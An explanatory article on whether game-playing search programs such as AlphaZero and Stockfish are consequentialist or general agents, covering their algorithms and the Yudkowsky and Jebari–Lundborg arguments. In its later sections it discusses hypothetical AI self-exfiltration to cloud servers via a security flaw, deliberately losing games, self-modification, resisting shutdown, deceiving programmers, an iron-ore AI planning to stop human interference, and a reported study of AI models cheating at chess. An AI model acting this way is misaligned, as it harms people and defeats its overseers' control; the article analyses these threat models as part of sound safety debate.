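# Whether superhuman game-playing search systems are consequentialist or general agents

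## How superhuman search systems choose a move

Superhuman game-playing search systems are programs that play games such as chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person and choose each move by working through possible continuations of the game. The best known are Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by a community of enthusiasts; and DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, by four games to one, when experts had thought play at that level was at least ten years off.

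Superhuman game-playing programs are a common example in arguments about what an artificial agent is. A chess engine looks ahead, compares where its moves lead and plays the one that comes out best. This looks much like pursuing a goal, but the engine does nothing except play chess. Some writers hold that such a program reasons about consequences, but only within a very small world. Others deny that it could ever become a general agent, or doubt that "agent" names a single property. A fair amount of this disagreement depends on what the programs compute.

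### Game trees and minimax

A game tree shows the positions that could follow from the current one, which is the root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, each reply is a branch to another, and so on until the game ends or the program stops searching. The positions where the branches end are the leaves.

Most game programs before AlphaGo shared a design that the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes as a pair of functions. The search function generates possible continuations, and the evaluation function scores the position at the end of each one. Alan Turing proposed this pairing in a 1952 paper, together with minimax, the rule that uses these scores to choose a move.

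Suppose White can either capture a pawn or castle, and Black has two replies to each. Positions are scored from White's side, so higher numbers are better for White. After the capture, Black's replies lead to positions worth +9 and −3. After castling, they lead to positions worth +1 and +2. Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so the capture is worth −3, castling is worth +1, and White castles. Minimax repeats this step up the tree, taking the maximum score where it is the program's turn and the minimum where it is the opponent's, and passing the result up one level each time. It assumes that the opponent uses the same scores and makes no mistakes.

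No practical program can follow every line to the end of the game, because the tree grows too quickly. With thirty legal moves in each position, two moves by each player produce 30⁴, or 810,000, leaves, and two more by each produce over 650 billion. A program therefore has to leave out most of the tree, stop early, and estimate the value of the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. If it could search every line to the end, it would need no evaluation function, because every leaf would be a win, a loss or a draw.

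### Cutting the tree and scoring the leaves

Alpha-beta pruning skips positions that cannot change the result of the search. Suppose the program in the example examines castling first and finds that it is worth +1. It then examines the capture, and the first reply it scores is the one worth −3. The capture can now be worth no more than −3, so the program can reject it without scoring the other reply. How much work this saves depends on the order of the moves. If the program had started with the capture, it would have had to score all four leaves.

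Real engines also prune in many riskier ways. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, describes the version of Stockfish that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish runs a shallow search before each deeper one to get a good move order. It also prunes on assumptions that usually hold in chess, such as that passing the turn would be worse than any real move. It searches forcing lines such as checks more deeply and unpromising moves less deeply. Deep Blue had a broadly similar design. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), write in *Deep Blue* that the reasons for its success included a strong emphasis on extending the search along forcing lines, a purpose-built chess chip and massively parallel hardware. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined 200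 million positions a second and Kasparov examined two, according to Schaeffer (2001) in *A Gamut of Games*.

Fast, wide search had already succeeded in earlier chess programs. The encyclopedia article *Computer Chess and Search* describes a playoff in which the program Belle convincingly beat one of the few remaining programs that judged moves on their merits and discarded some early. The article calls the result perhaps the best evidence at the time that searching deeper more than makes up for missing chess knowledge.

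The engine still has to score the leaves. The 2016 version of Stockfish used a long list of features written by people, such as the material on each side, the mobility of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The developers gave each feature a weight, set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the engine added up the weighted features. An extra knight might add 3 points and an exposed king take away half a point, for a total of 2.5. This sum is badly wrong in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the engine first played out any pending captures and checks, a step called quiescence search, and scored the quiet position that resulted. It did little or none of this in the opening, where it took its moves from a prepared book, or in endgames with six pieces or fewer (sometimes seven), where it looked up the best move in a precalculated table.

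Stockfish 12 later introduced a small neural network for evaluating positions, and Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation altogether. Stockfish's developers trained version 18's networks on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. They claim that Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more Elo points, a lead that corresponds to taking about 56% of the points in a match. The term "classical engine" therefore now describes Stockfish's search much better than its evaluation.

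### AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero dropped both the handwritten evaluation and alpha-beta search. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) is the peer-reviewed account. AlphaZero uses a deep neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each move, as a first guess at which moves deserve attention. The value output is a single number that estimates the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. AlphaGo had used two separate networks for these jobs, and DeepMind tested their contributions by switching parts off. Writers still refer to a policy network and a value network even when one network does both jobs.

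The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree selectively and spends most of its effort on moves that look promising or that it has so far little explored. The name is something of a leftover. Earlier programs of this kind scored a leaf by sampling random games from it, hence "Monte Carlo"; AlphaZero uses the value output instead. The search consists of many short passes through the tree, or simulations, 800 of them per move during training. Each simulation starts at the current position and descends by choosing, at every position it meets, the move with the largest value of

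Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the earlier simulations that went through this move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P is the probability that the policy output gave the move. N is the number of earlier simulations that chose any move from this position, and n is the number that chose this one. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, an exploration bonus that is large for a move with a high P and shrinks as n grows.

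In an example position with N = 100 and c = 1.5, the network gave move A the highest probability, and A has had most of the visits. Move B started with a low probability but has done slightly better so far.

| Move | Q | P | n | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 80 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.111 | ≈ 0.211 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.1 | 19 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 20 = 0.075 | 0.225 |

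B has the larger total, so the simulation explores B next. (The other legal moves, say twenty-five of them, share the one remaining visit and the remaining 0.3 of the probability. At about 0.012 each, an unvisited one scores 0.18 and has to wait.)

A fixed c of 1.5 is a simplification. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) set c to 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652), using constants they took from AlphaZero for board games. This value stays close to 1.25 for the first few hundred visits and passes 5 by the millionth, so a very long search explores somewhat more than it would under the simple formula.

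The descent ends when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. In a step called expansion, the program adds that position and runs the network on it once. The policy output supplies P for each move from the new position, and each move starts with zero visits and a Q of zero. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the actual result from the rules instead of an estimate.

In the next step, the backup, the program carries the new value back along the path to the root. It adds one to the visit count of every move on the path and updates each move's running average, reversing the value's sign at alternate levels because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Suppose the simulation through B found a strong reply for the opponent and returned −0.25. B's average falls from 0.15 to 0.13, its visit count rises to 20, and its total drops to about 0.202. A's total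 has risen slightly to about 0.212, so the next simulation goes to A.

When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits at the root, which isn't always the one with the highest average. If the search in the example stopped now, AlphaZero would play A, which has 80 visits, even though B's average is higher (0.13 against 0.10). An average over a few visits can easily change, whereas a large visit count means the search has kept choosing that move as evidence came in. Given more time, B would overtake A in visits if its average held up. Silver and colleagues show such a shift in one search from a game against Stockfish, which they followed from a hundred simulations to a million. The program explored pushing a pawn to c6 but in the end pushed one to d5.

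Averaging includes outcomes that a competent opponent would prevent, which minimax ignores. In the earlier example, the plain average of +9 and −3 is +3, which would make the capture look better than castling. The search avoids this because its selection rule also applies on Black's turns, where it favours replies that are good for Black. After a hundred visits to the capture, perhaps 95 have gone to the reply worth −3, and the average is −2.4. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that with unlimited simulations, this kind of search converges on the minimax value. Averaging may even help before that point. Silver and colleagues suggest in the preprint that a neural network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out in an average over many leaves, whereas minimax carries them straight to the root.

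In the published chess match, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and it also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time. At least against the engines of 2018, a much narrower search with better guidance was enough to win, so the lesson of Belle's victory, that searching more positions wins games, no longer held.

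### Training by self-play

This search depends on a network with useful outputs. AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its outputs are noise at first. It improves through self-play, training on games that the program plays against itself.

In each training game the search picks the moves for both sides. It picks them in proportion to their visit counts, and the program adds some random noise to the probabilities at the root, so that the games vary. When a game ends, the program scores it as z = −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game then yields a lesson in two parts: the search ended up with this distribution of visits, which the designers write as π, and the game ended with this result. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights θ so as to reduce

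(z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the value output v was 0.2, the penalty is 1.44 if the player lost and 0.64 if the player won. The second term, a sum over the moves, is smallest when the policy output p matches the distribution of visits. The last term discourages very large weights, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

The second term accounts for much of the network's improvement. In the example, the network had given move B a probability of 0.1, and the search gave B 20 of its 101 visits, or about 0.2. Training therefore pushes the network towards 0.2 for B in positions like this one. The next search starts from better probabilities, looks further ahead with the same number of simulations, and produces a better target. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, let a new network generate games only after it had won more than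 55% of its games against the current one. AlphaZero drops this test and always uses the latest weights.

The program trained for chess over 700,000 rounds of adjustment, which took about nine hours on thousands of specialised processors. It first outperformed Stockfish after four hours. Silver and colleagues report 44 million training games in the preprint.

### The playing system and the training process

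The name "AlphaZero" refers to both a playing system and the training process that produced it. The playing system is the trained network, with its weights fixed, together with the search that uses it. The training process changed the network's weights over millions of games.

Treating the training process and the playing system as one thing causes confusion. The statement that AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go describes the training process. DeepMind trained a separate instance for each game, and the chess instance cannot play shogi. Its policy output has 4,672 places for chess moves, where the shogi network has 11,259, and it cannot take a shogi board as input. The playing system also does not learn during a match. It builds a search tree and updates the averages in it, but its weights do not change. The training process reduces the prediction error in the formula above, which the playing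 system never calculates.

Some disputes over agency depend on whether a writer means the playing system or the training process. The usual definition of an agent in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn to act from rewards, does not settle which one is meant. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent as something that interacts with an external environment. It keeps an internal state, chooses actions from that state by a rule (its policy), and updates the state from what it observes. Murphy adds that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. In AlphaZero, the playing system chooses actions, but finding a good policy is mostly the job of the training process.

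Stockfish divides in the same way, though less neatly, into the playing system that users download and the project that improves it. In that project, people write code, train networks and test each new version against the last.

### What the designers fix

AlphaZero's designers describe it as learning from nothing but the rules, which give its search substantial help. Schrittwieser and colleagues, whose later system MuZero learns a model to use in place of the rules, identify three ways AlphaZero's search uses them. A perfect simulator works out the position that follows each move. It also lists the legal moves at every point in the tree, and the program sets the probability of all other moves to zero. Finally, it detects when a game is over, so the search stops there.

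The designers also decide what counts as a good result. A win is +1 whether it takes thirty moves or two hundred. There are no rewards along the way, so losing a queen matters only if it changes the expected result. Neither play nor training can change this scoring.

The program looks no further ahead than the end of the game. The search itself usually stops well before then, and the value output estimates the outcome from that point. No quantity in the program represents anything that happens after the game, such as the next game. In training, the designers also set a maximum number of moves for chess and shogi, and games that exceeded it were stopped and counted as draws. Beyond this, Silver and colleagues list only two pieces of knowledge about the particular game: the grid layout of the network's inputs and outputs, and the typical number of legal moves, which sets the amount of exploration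 noise.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

A few terms recur throughout the arguments about these systems, and writers do not always use them alike.

Consequentialist reasoning is choosing an action because one predicts it will lead to an outcome one prefers. The term describes a way of thinking, not consequentialism in ethics, the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its results. People disagree about whether a system chooses a move because of such a prediction, since it might produce the same move without one.

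In the broadest usage, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Many writers add further requirements, and much of the disagreement is about which ones to add.

An agent is more general the wider the range of situations in which it can act towards its goals. A system with a narrow domain predicts and chooses only within a bounded set of states and actions, such as the legal positions and moves of Go. Strength is a separate measure from generality, so a program can be the best player in the world and have almost no generality.

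A world model is an internal means of predicting how actions change states. The word "world" can be misleading, because the model may cover only a single board game, or it may also cover the room and the human opponent.

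## The view that search is consequentialist reasoning within a narrow domain

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He holds that a chess program that searches does reason about consequences, but only within chess. The fullest account of this view is on Arbital, a reference site. He wrote much of its material on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.

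### Means and ends on a chessboard

Predicting that a system will reason as a consequentialist means assuming that it has several abilities. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes them using a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. If we predict that this AI will make itself smarter when it gets the chance, we assume that it can forecast what will happen if it does and if it doesn't, and that it will forecast more paperclips if it does. We also assume that it ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips and does whatever it forecasts will produce the most. If it couldn't foresee the effects of self-improvement, it would have no reason to improve itself, however highly it ranked paperclips.

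Ranking the outcomes is not enough to choose a move when the forecasts are uncertain. Suppose one chess move always leads to a draw, and another wins six times in ten and loses the other four. Preferring a win to a draw and a draw to a loss does not settle which move to play. According to Arbital, a coherent agent therefore needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. With AlphaZero's scores of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the risky move has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the safe move has 0, so the program chooses the risky move.

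A chess program that searches meets all of these conditions, as long as the outcomes are board positions. Its search tree supplies the forecasts, its evaluation function ranks them, and the program chooses its move based on that ranking. The forecasts don't have to be conscious, or even very accurate, to meet the conditions.

A person in the same position might well take the draw if it was enough to win the tournament. Arbital uses a longer chain to explain what chess programs lack. A chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the tournament pays prize money, the money rents a car, and the car goes to the supermarket to get milk. A person can plan along the whole chain, and the later links can change their choice of move, whereas AlphaZero forecasts only to the end of the game.

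The Arbital article calls planning along such a chain "cross-domain consequentialism" and treats it as a critical part of human intelligence. An AI that could learn many domains and reason across them "would start to be a consequentialist about the real world". On this account, a chess program and a shopper do the same kind of reasoning when they look ahead, but the shopper's forecasts cover far more of the world.

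### Results without forecasts

Arbital calls something pseudoconsequentialist if it reliably leads to an outcome that it never forecasts. One example is a program that has learned the video game Pong from rewards. It may contain nothing that predicts what will happen if the paddle moves up, and may only repeat the responses that won before. Those responses keep winning because Pong stays the same, so it is still roughly true that the paddle moved up because the move would win.

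Natural selection is a much more powerful example. Spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, and it is roughly fair to say that evolution designed the web for that purpose. But evolution has no mind and no model of the future. Spiders whose genes produced useful webs left more descendants, and over millions of years this had much the same effect as planning.

The difference between natural selection and planning shows when circumstances change. Human desires evolved in an environment where acting on them tended to produce children. When people invented birth control, natural selection did not immediately adjust those desires, whereas a planner whose goal was more descendants would have noticed the change at once.

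A similar test works for chess. Suppose someone changed the rules so that stalemating the opponent counted as a win, and updated the program's simulator to match. A program that only repeated what had worked in the past would keep avoiding stalemate. AlphaZero's search would score stalemates as wins as soon as it reached them. But its network would still reflect the old rules, and would undervalue positions where the stalemate was too far ahead for the search to reach. So AlphaZero combines a search that forecasts with a network whose first guesses are closer to the Pong player's habits.

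A record of wins is not enough to support Yudkowsky's view, because the Pong player wins too. The argument has to rest on how the program arrives at its moves.

### Being surer of the win than of the move

Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves to build something that played better than they did, but they still knew it would play to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this combination of unpredictable moves and a known goal after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose attempt at a story about a superhumanly intelligent person was rejected on the grounds that nobody could write it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as an observer grows more confident in a chess program's strength, the result becomes easier to predict and the next move harder.

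Suppose you are playing against Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for each of its legal moves. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5%. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the probabilities you wrote down. Your expectations about the next move are identical for the two opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

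You would also react differently to a surprise. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has found something good and that your position is worse than you believed, whereas if RandomBlue makes one, you conclude that it has probably blundered. The probabilities you wrote down don't include your belief that Deep Blue picks its moves for their consequences.

The thought experiment describes this belief without proving it. An observer should react the same way to Deep Blue as to a program that looked up its moves in an enormous table prepared by somebody else's search. The argument also applies only to games that the observer cannot solve. In noughts and crosses, you can know the best moves, so no opponent can surprise you by playing better.

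### Explaining a move by the win it leads to

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, goes further and argues that when a chess program is far better than people, a person trying to guess its next move can do no better than ask which move wins. Observers could explain early programs' moves by quirks, such as a habit of moving the queen too much or a poor grasp of the centre, but these explanations stopped helping as the programs improved. Yudkowsky compares a modern program with a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that will in fact lead to a win, though the program is not that good.

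Yudkowsky posted these comments while AlphaGo was winning its third game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Professional commentators had thought Lee was doing well in the first two games until the advantage somehow shifted. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had been shrinking steadily all along, through small errors no human could see. If he was right, the usual explanations in terms of territory and points were misleading, and the best explanation of AlphaGo's moves was the position they eventually led to.

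After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partially invalidated what he had written. He also suggested that the games might have looked close because of a quirk of Monte Carlo search, the kind of explanation he had said no longer worked. He maintained that the argument held unchanged for chess.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* makes a more cautious claim, even about chess. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can never think of a better way to achieve the agent's goal. The article says that modern chess programs have not reached this standard relative to people in general, because an apparent mistake may be a real one. It recommends treating them as efficient relative to ordinary people, but not relative to an international grandmaster with hours to think. The exception would have to be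 broader for Go, where comparatively weak opponents have beaten superhuman programs.

In a comment under Arbital's main article, a reader raises a different problem by imagining two superhuman engines, UberTal and UberPetrosian. They are named after the world chess champions Mikhail Tal, a daring attacker, and Tigran Petrosian, who was famously hard to beat. A human expert could never beat either engine, but could watch them play each other and reliably tell which was which. The reader asks whether this would contradict the claim that only the win explains their moves.

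UberTal would contradict the version with the time machine. Suppose two moves win in some position, one a spectacular sacrifice and the other a quiet retreat. Someone who knows only that the engine will play a winning move has to treat them as equally likely. Someone who knows that the engine is UberTal might give the sacrifice an 80% chance, and would usually be right. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that anyone who could forecast a systematic difference between the program and the time machine would have found a flaw in the program. The second observer can forecast such a difference, but it isn't a flaw, because both moves win.

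Arbital's own claim, that no other description of a strong player's moves takes precedence over their consequences, is more careful and is consistent with the example. If the sacrifice threw away the win, UberTal would retreat. The engine's style would help to predict its choice between equally good moves, but wouldn't make it choose a worse one. AlphaZero's scoring leaves plenty of room for such preferences because it treats all wins alike. The reader also wonders whether styles would fade as engines got stronger. They wouldn't have to if some positions still offered several equally good moves.

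### AlphaGo, GPT-2 and a blender

The blogger Scott Alexander questioned Yudkowsky about consequentialism in a chatroom in 2022, and the transcript appeared in January 2023. They begin this part of the discussion with the video game Minecraft. Alexander asks whether an AI trained with rewards for achievements, such as finding diamonds or slaying dragons, would single-mindedly pursue the next achievement or develop a collection of drives, for food or good tools, as humans did from evolution.

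Yudkowsky replies that it depends on whether the AI is general. As an example of a specialised system, he imagines AlphaMiner, built like AlphaGo. Training would remove any tendency that made the system achieve less, if that tendency showed up during training. The resulting system would look single-minded to people, but a superintelligent observer would still see it doing all sorts of strange things instead of making the best move.

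In Yudkowsky's view, systems of this type are more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, because tree search is such a large and built-in part of them. This is plausible, since people do a great deal out of habit, without searching through possible outcomes. But he offers no way to measure the difference, and his comparison considers only how decisions are made, not what they are about.

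Yudkowsky thinks that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is far less consequentialist than a human. This puzzles Alexander, since GPT-2 seems to have the goal of imitating text and pursues it very consistently. Yudkowsky answers that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having the goal of blending them. He would think differently about a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into wherever the apples were and blended those. If it did this more than once, in different houses, he would conclude that it probably had some consequentialism in it, because it is very unlikely to reach the same end from different starting points unless something is steering it there.

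This test is based on behaviour, whereas he calls AlphaGo consequentialist because of its mechanism. The two criteria give the same result for AlphaGo, but only on the board. There, it reaches winning positions from a huge variety of earlier ones, against opponents who are trying to stop it, and tree search explains how. But if someone unplugs the computer, AlphaGo does nothing about it.

The verdict on GPT-2 is less certain. Yudkowsky says it very probably does not check possible paths to a preferred destination, but admits that nobody knows what goes on inside it. He adds that the training process that created GPT-2 is itself "sort of consequentialist", much as evolution is in Arbital's account. The verdict may not apply to GPT-2's far more capable successors because, as Arbital points out, an AI that imitates a person making plans must represent that planning somewhere inside itself.

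### What AlphaGo would do if it were more consequentialist

Alexander then asks why Yudkowsky considers AlphaGo only moderately consequentialist, given how much it searches. The two arrive at three things that a more dangerous system might do, each of which would make it more consequentialist about Go.

- It might lose some games on purpose, so that human opponents would think they had a chance and play more often, which would let it win more games in total.
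- It might exploit a security flaw to copy itself onto poorly defended cloud servers, where the copies could play and win more games.
- It might rewrite parts of its own code and test whether the new version won more games.

For Yudkowsky, the first two of these would count only if the system did them without being trained to. A program that had learned by trial and error to lose occasionally would be no different from one that had learned to play Pong. His example of deliberate losing that would count is a system that had acquired the goal of winning as many games as possible and had then learned enough human psychology to predict who would come back for another game. Rewriting its own code would count even if the system had been trained to do it.

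All three behaviours depend on a wider world model than AlphaGo has. Losing on purpose requires a model of people, copying itself requires a model of computers and networks, and rewriting its code requires treating its own program as something it can change. Losing on purpose also requires a different goal. AlphaGo scores only the game in progress, and a system with only that game as its goal would have no reason to lose it, however well it modelled people. It might still have a reason to rewrite its code or take over more computers, if there was time before its next move.

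Alexander asks whether AlphaGo may already be about as consequentialist as its abilities allow. Yudkowsky says maybe, but imagines a program that searches the tree of Go moves by brute force, on an impossibly powerful computer with just enough power to play about as well as AlphaGo. This program would be a purer consequentialist because less of its skill would come from trained intuition, but its domain would be just as narrow. A system can therefore choose in a highly consequentialist way within a very narrow domain. Yudkowsky says AlphaGo is a weak consequentialist mostly because its domain is so narrow.

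This is also his reason for thinking that AlphaGo will not try to improve itself. The paperclip maximiser would improve itself because it could compare a future in which it did so with one in which it didn't. AlphaGo also compares futures, but these are only board positions, which don't include AlphaGo itself. Its possible actions are to place a stone or pass. More search would not add "get better at Go" to those actions, even though getting better would help it win.

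### Structure and danger

Yudkowsky claims that AlphaGo chooses moves by forecasting their consequences, but his claim about danger requires more than this. According to Arbital, strategies such as resisting shutdown and deceiving programmers arise from some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant domains. AlphaGo is consequentialist but lacks a grasp of those domains. Yudkowsky noted in 2016 that it probably had no model of humans and did not represent that it was playing Lee rather than another computer. If it seemed weaker than it was, this was probably a side effect of how Go works rather than an attempt to hide its strength.

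The online post *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that even the first claim is too strong. A chess program doesn't react when its opponent makes an illegal move, doesn't bait weaker players into mistakes and doesn't seek out more games. The author accepts that the program optimises for winning, or something close to it, among legal moves. But many utility functions would produce the same legal moves, only a few of them would look like trying to win in the wider world, and nothing in training favours those few. The author therefore sees no reason to say that the program is trying to win rather than that it has some other goal that would produce the same moves.

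A member of MIRI's staff replied that chess programs are safe because they are not very general, whether or not they pursue goals. They have so few possible outputs that someone could list them all in advance and check that none was harmful. Much of the disagreement is over the word "goal". Unlike the MIRI employee, the author reserves it for an aim that would still describe the system's behaviour outside the game. They agree about what a chess program will do and that it is harmless.

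The range of actions available to a system makes a practical difference. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports on a study in which some general AI models cheated at chess against Stockfish, which a program limited to legal moves cannot do.

Yudkowsky's view implies that a system which chose as AlphaGo does, but with forecasts that covered people, computers and itself, would be dangerous. AlphaGo cannot show that such a system is possible. The MIRI employee uses chess more modestly, as proof that a machine can pursue one end at a superhuman level over a long series of moves. He thinks that if a machine can do this in a game with a few variables, machines could plausibly do it eventually with vastly more. Chess is a favourable case, though, because the program gets a perfect simulator and an exact definition of winning. A system that planned in the real world would have to learn an imperfect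 model of it, and its designers would have to find another way to specify success.

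## The view that a specialised agent cannot make itself general

Yudkowsky holds that a program that planned as AlphaGo does would be dangerous if its forecasts covered people, computers and itself. Karim Jebari, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and Joakim Lundborg argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a game-playing program could not reach that point just by getting better at its game. They posted a preprint in December 2019 and published a revised version in the journal *AI & Society* in October 2020.

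Jebari and Lundborg are willing to call AlphaZero an agent, and even superintelligent at chess. They think it will not act outside chess because none of its desires would lead it to, and playing better chess does not change those desires.

### The argument

1. To act, an agent needs beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be.
2. An agent is general to the extent that its desires are "productive", meaning that they can direct its behaviour in a diverse set of situations.
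3. An agent can get a new desire only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
4. An unproductive desire cannot give rise to a more productive one.
5. So a specialised agent such as AlphaZero, whose desires are all unproductive, cannot become general by improving itself.

The first premise is the standard theory of action in philosophy, often called Humean after David Hume. It holds that action depends on both beliefs and desires, and that more accurate beliefs do not by themselves determine what an agent desires. Neither beliefs nor desires have to be conscious. In the preprint, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about, and a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them helps to predict what it does (the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance"). A thermostat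 meets this test. AlphaGo Zero meets a somewhat different one in *Instrumental Robots*, which credits it with states that represent the board and can therefore count as part of what makes it an agent.

The second premise concerns whether a desire can lead to new desires. A hungry rabbit that believes there is salad nearby forms a desire to eat that salad, and elsewhere its hunger would lead to a different desire. A thermostat's only desire is to switch on the air conditioning when its reading passes a threshold, and this doesn't lead to any others. If the sun shines on the thermometer, the thermostat will cool a room that is already cold. Jebari and Lundborg don't call this stupid, because the thermostat has no desire about the room.

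Their third premise relies on a difference between learning facts and acquiring aims. Looking out of the window can show someone that they are wrong to believe it is raining, but it can't correct a wish for rain in the same way. A gardener who learns that her beans are dying may come to want rain, but only because she already wanted beans. AlphaZero could therefore learn a great deal without acquiring any new desires, except those that served desires it already had.

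AlphaZero does form new desires in this sense. Its desire for a winning position can lead it to want to move a pawn from d2 to d3. An AI that wanted paperclips could similarly form a desire to beat AlphaZero at chess if it thought winning would lead to more paperclips. But AlphaZero could not come to want paperclips, however well it played.

The fourth premise is nearly true by definition. Let S(d) be the set of situations in which a desire d can direct behaviour, either by itself or through desires it produces. If d produces e, then wherever e directs behaviour, d does too, through e. So S(e) is contained in S(d), which means the new desire cannot direct behaviour in any situation where the old one cannot.

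The premise needs a measure of diversity that never falls when situations are added. Jebari and Lundborg's measure can fall, because it is based on how much a typical member of a set differs from the member most similar to it. For example, two points at 0 and 10 on a line are each 10 away from their nearest neighbour, but adding a third point at 0.1 lowers the average distance to about 3.4. This is a small technical problem, since a suitable measure is easy to supply.

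A bigger difficulty is how to tell that AlphaZero's desires are unproductive in the first place.

### A winning position and a won match

In the preprint, Jebari and Lundborg describe AlphaZero as wanting to organise the pieces on a chessboard into a winning position, according to the rules. They say it lacks "the more productive desire to win chess matches", and that if it had this desire and adequate beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

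This fits AlphaZero, which is scored only on the current game. But the example changes more than the program's desire. To persuade people to play, the program would also need to know about people and be able to talk to them.

Suppose the program's desire stays the same and it gains only the relevant knowledge and the ability to send messages. It could then offer its opponent money to play a legal but losing move. That move would lead to a winning position under the rules, so by Jebari and Lundborg's own definition, an agent that wants such a position and expects a bribe to work is disposed to offer one. The supposedly unproductive desire would then direct behaviour outside the game.

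Defenders of this view could reply that AlphaZero wants to reach a winning position only by choosing good moves, and that this desire would stay narrow whatever the program learned. But AlphaZero's scoring doesn't distinguish this desire from a desire to win by any means. The designers never had to exclude bribery, because the search considers only moves.

### Spontaneous and accidental emergence

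Jebari and Lundborg argue against a scenario they find in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom warned that agent-like behaviour might "emerge spontaneously" from powerful search processes, and suggested it may be better to create agents on purpose. Jebari and Lundborg take spontaneous emergence to mean that a specialised agent becomes general as a by-product of getting better at what it does.

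They contrast this with accidental emergence, in which researchers build a general agent and mistake it for a specialised one. Their example is Iron Ore AI, a machine whose goal is to produce pig iron from iron ore. At first it has few beliefs and little intelligence, so its makers think it is specialised. It then discovers that it can make more iron if it becomes more intelligent. Eventually it learns that a lot of ore lies under human settlements, that removing the settlements is the most effective way to reach it, and that people would resent this. It starts planning how to stop them from interfering.

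Iron Ore AI does not contradict the argument, because its desire was productive from the start. Jebari and Lundborg compare the AI to a dog, a very general agent that lacks only intelligence. They doubt that anyone would build such a machine by mistake, though they leave their full case against this scenario for elsewhere.

The example makes the earlier difficulty worse, because Iron Ore AI would have looked just like a specialised machine before it learned about the settlements. Jebari and Lundborg call its desire productive because of what it would do once the machine knew more, but they judge AlphaZero's desire for a winning position by what it does with knowledge of a chessboard. By the first standard, AlphaZero's desire might turn out to be productive too.

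### Self-preservation, evolution and robots

In the preprint, Jebari and Lundborg consider several objections, including that any agent with a goal would learn to preserve itself, given enough knowledge. The physicist Max Tegmark's example is a game in which a computer steers a character through a maze and scores points for saving sheep. Tegmark argues that the computer acquires a desire to stay alive because a wolf can kill the character. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the computer has only learned which sequence of moves scores best, and would not avoid other predators.

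That is a good answer for a program that has memorised a route. A program that searches, as AlphaZero does, would avoid a new predator the first time it met one, provided its simulator included the predator, because its character can't save sheep if it is dead. Even so, the program would be protecting a character on a screen, which is very different from protecting the computer it runs on.

Evolution looks like a counterexample, since general animals descend from very specialised ancestors. Jebari and Lundborg answer that selection pressure acts from outside, as "a kind of 'programmer'", and needed random variation and billions of years. They concede that an AI could become more general this way without human involvement, but consider it unlikely because evolutionary computation is slow unless researchers guide it. However, outside influences need not be as slow as natural selection, since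 AlphaZero's training also changes the player from outside and took only hours.

Another objection is based on a comparison between a program's training and pain. A program that learns from losing at chess would need a new measure of failure to learn Tetris, whereas an animal that gets hurt learns to avoid many similar dangers. Jebari and Lundborg accept that a machine that felt pain as animals do would be very general, but they think nobody is close to building one.

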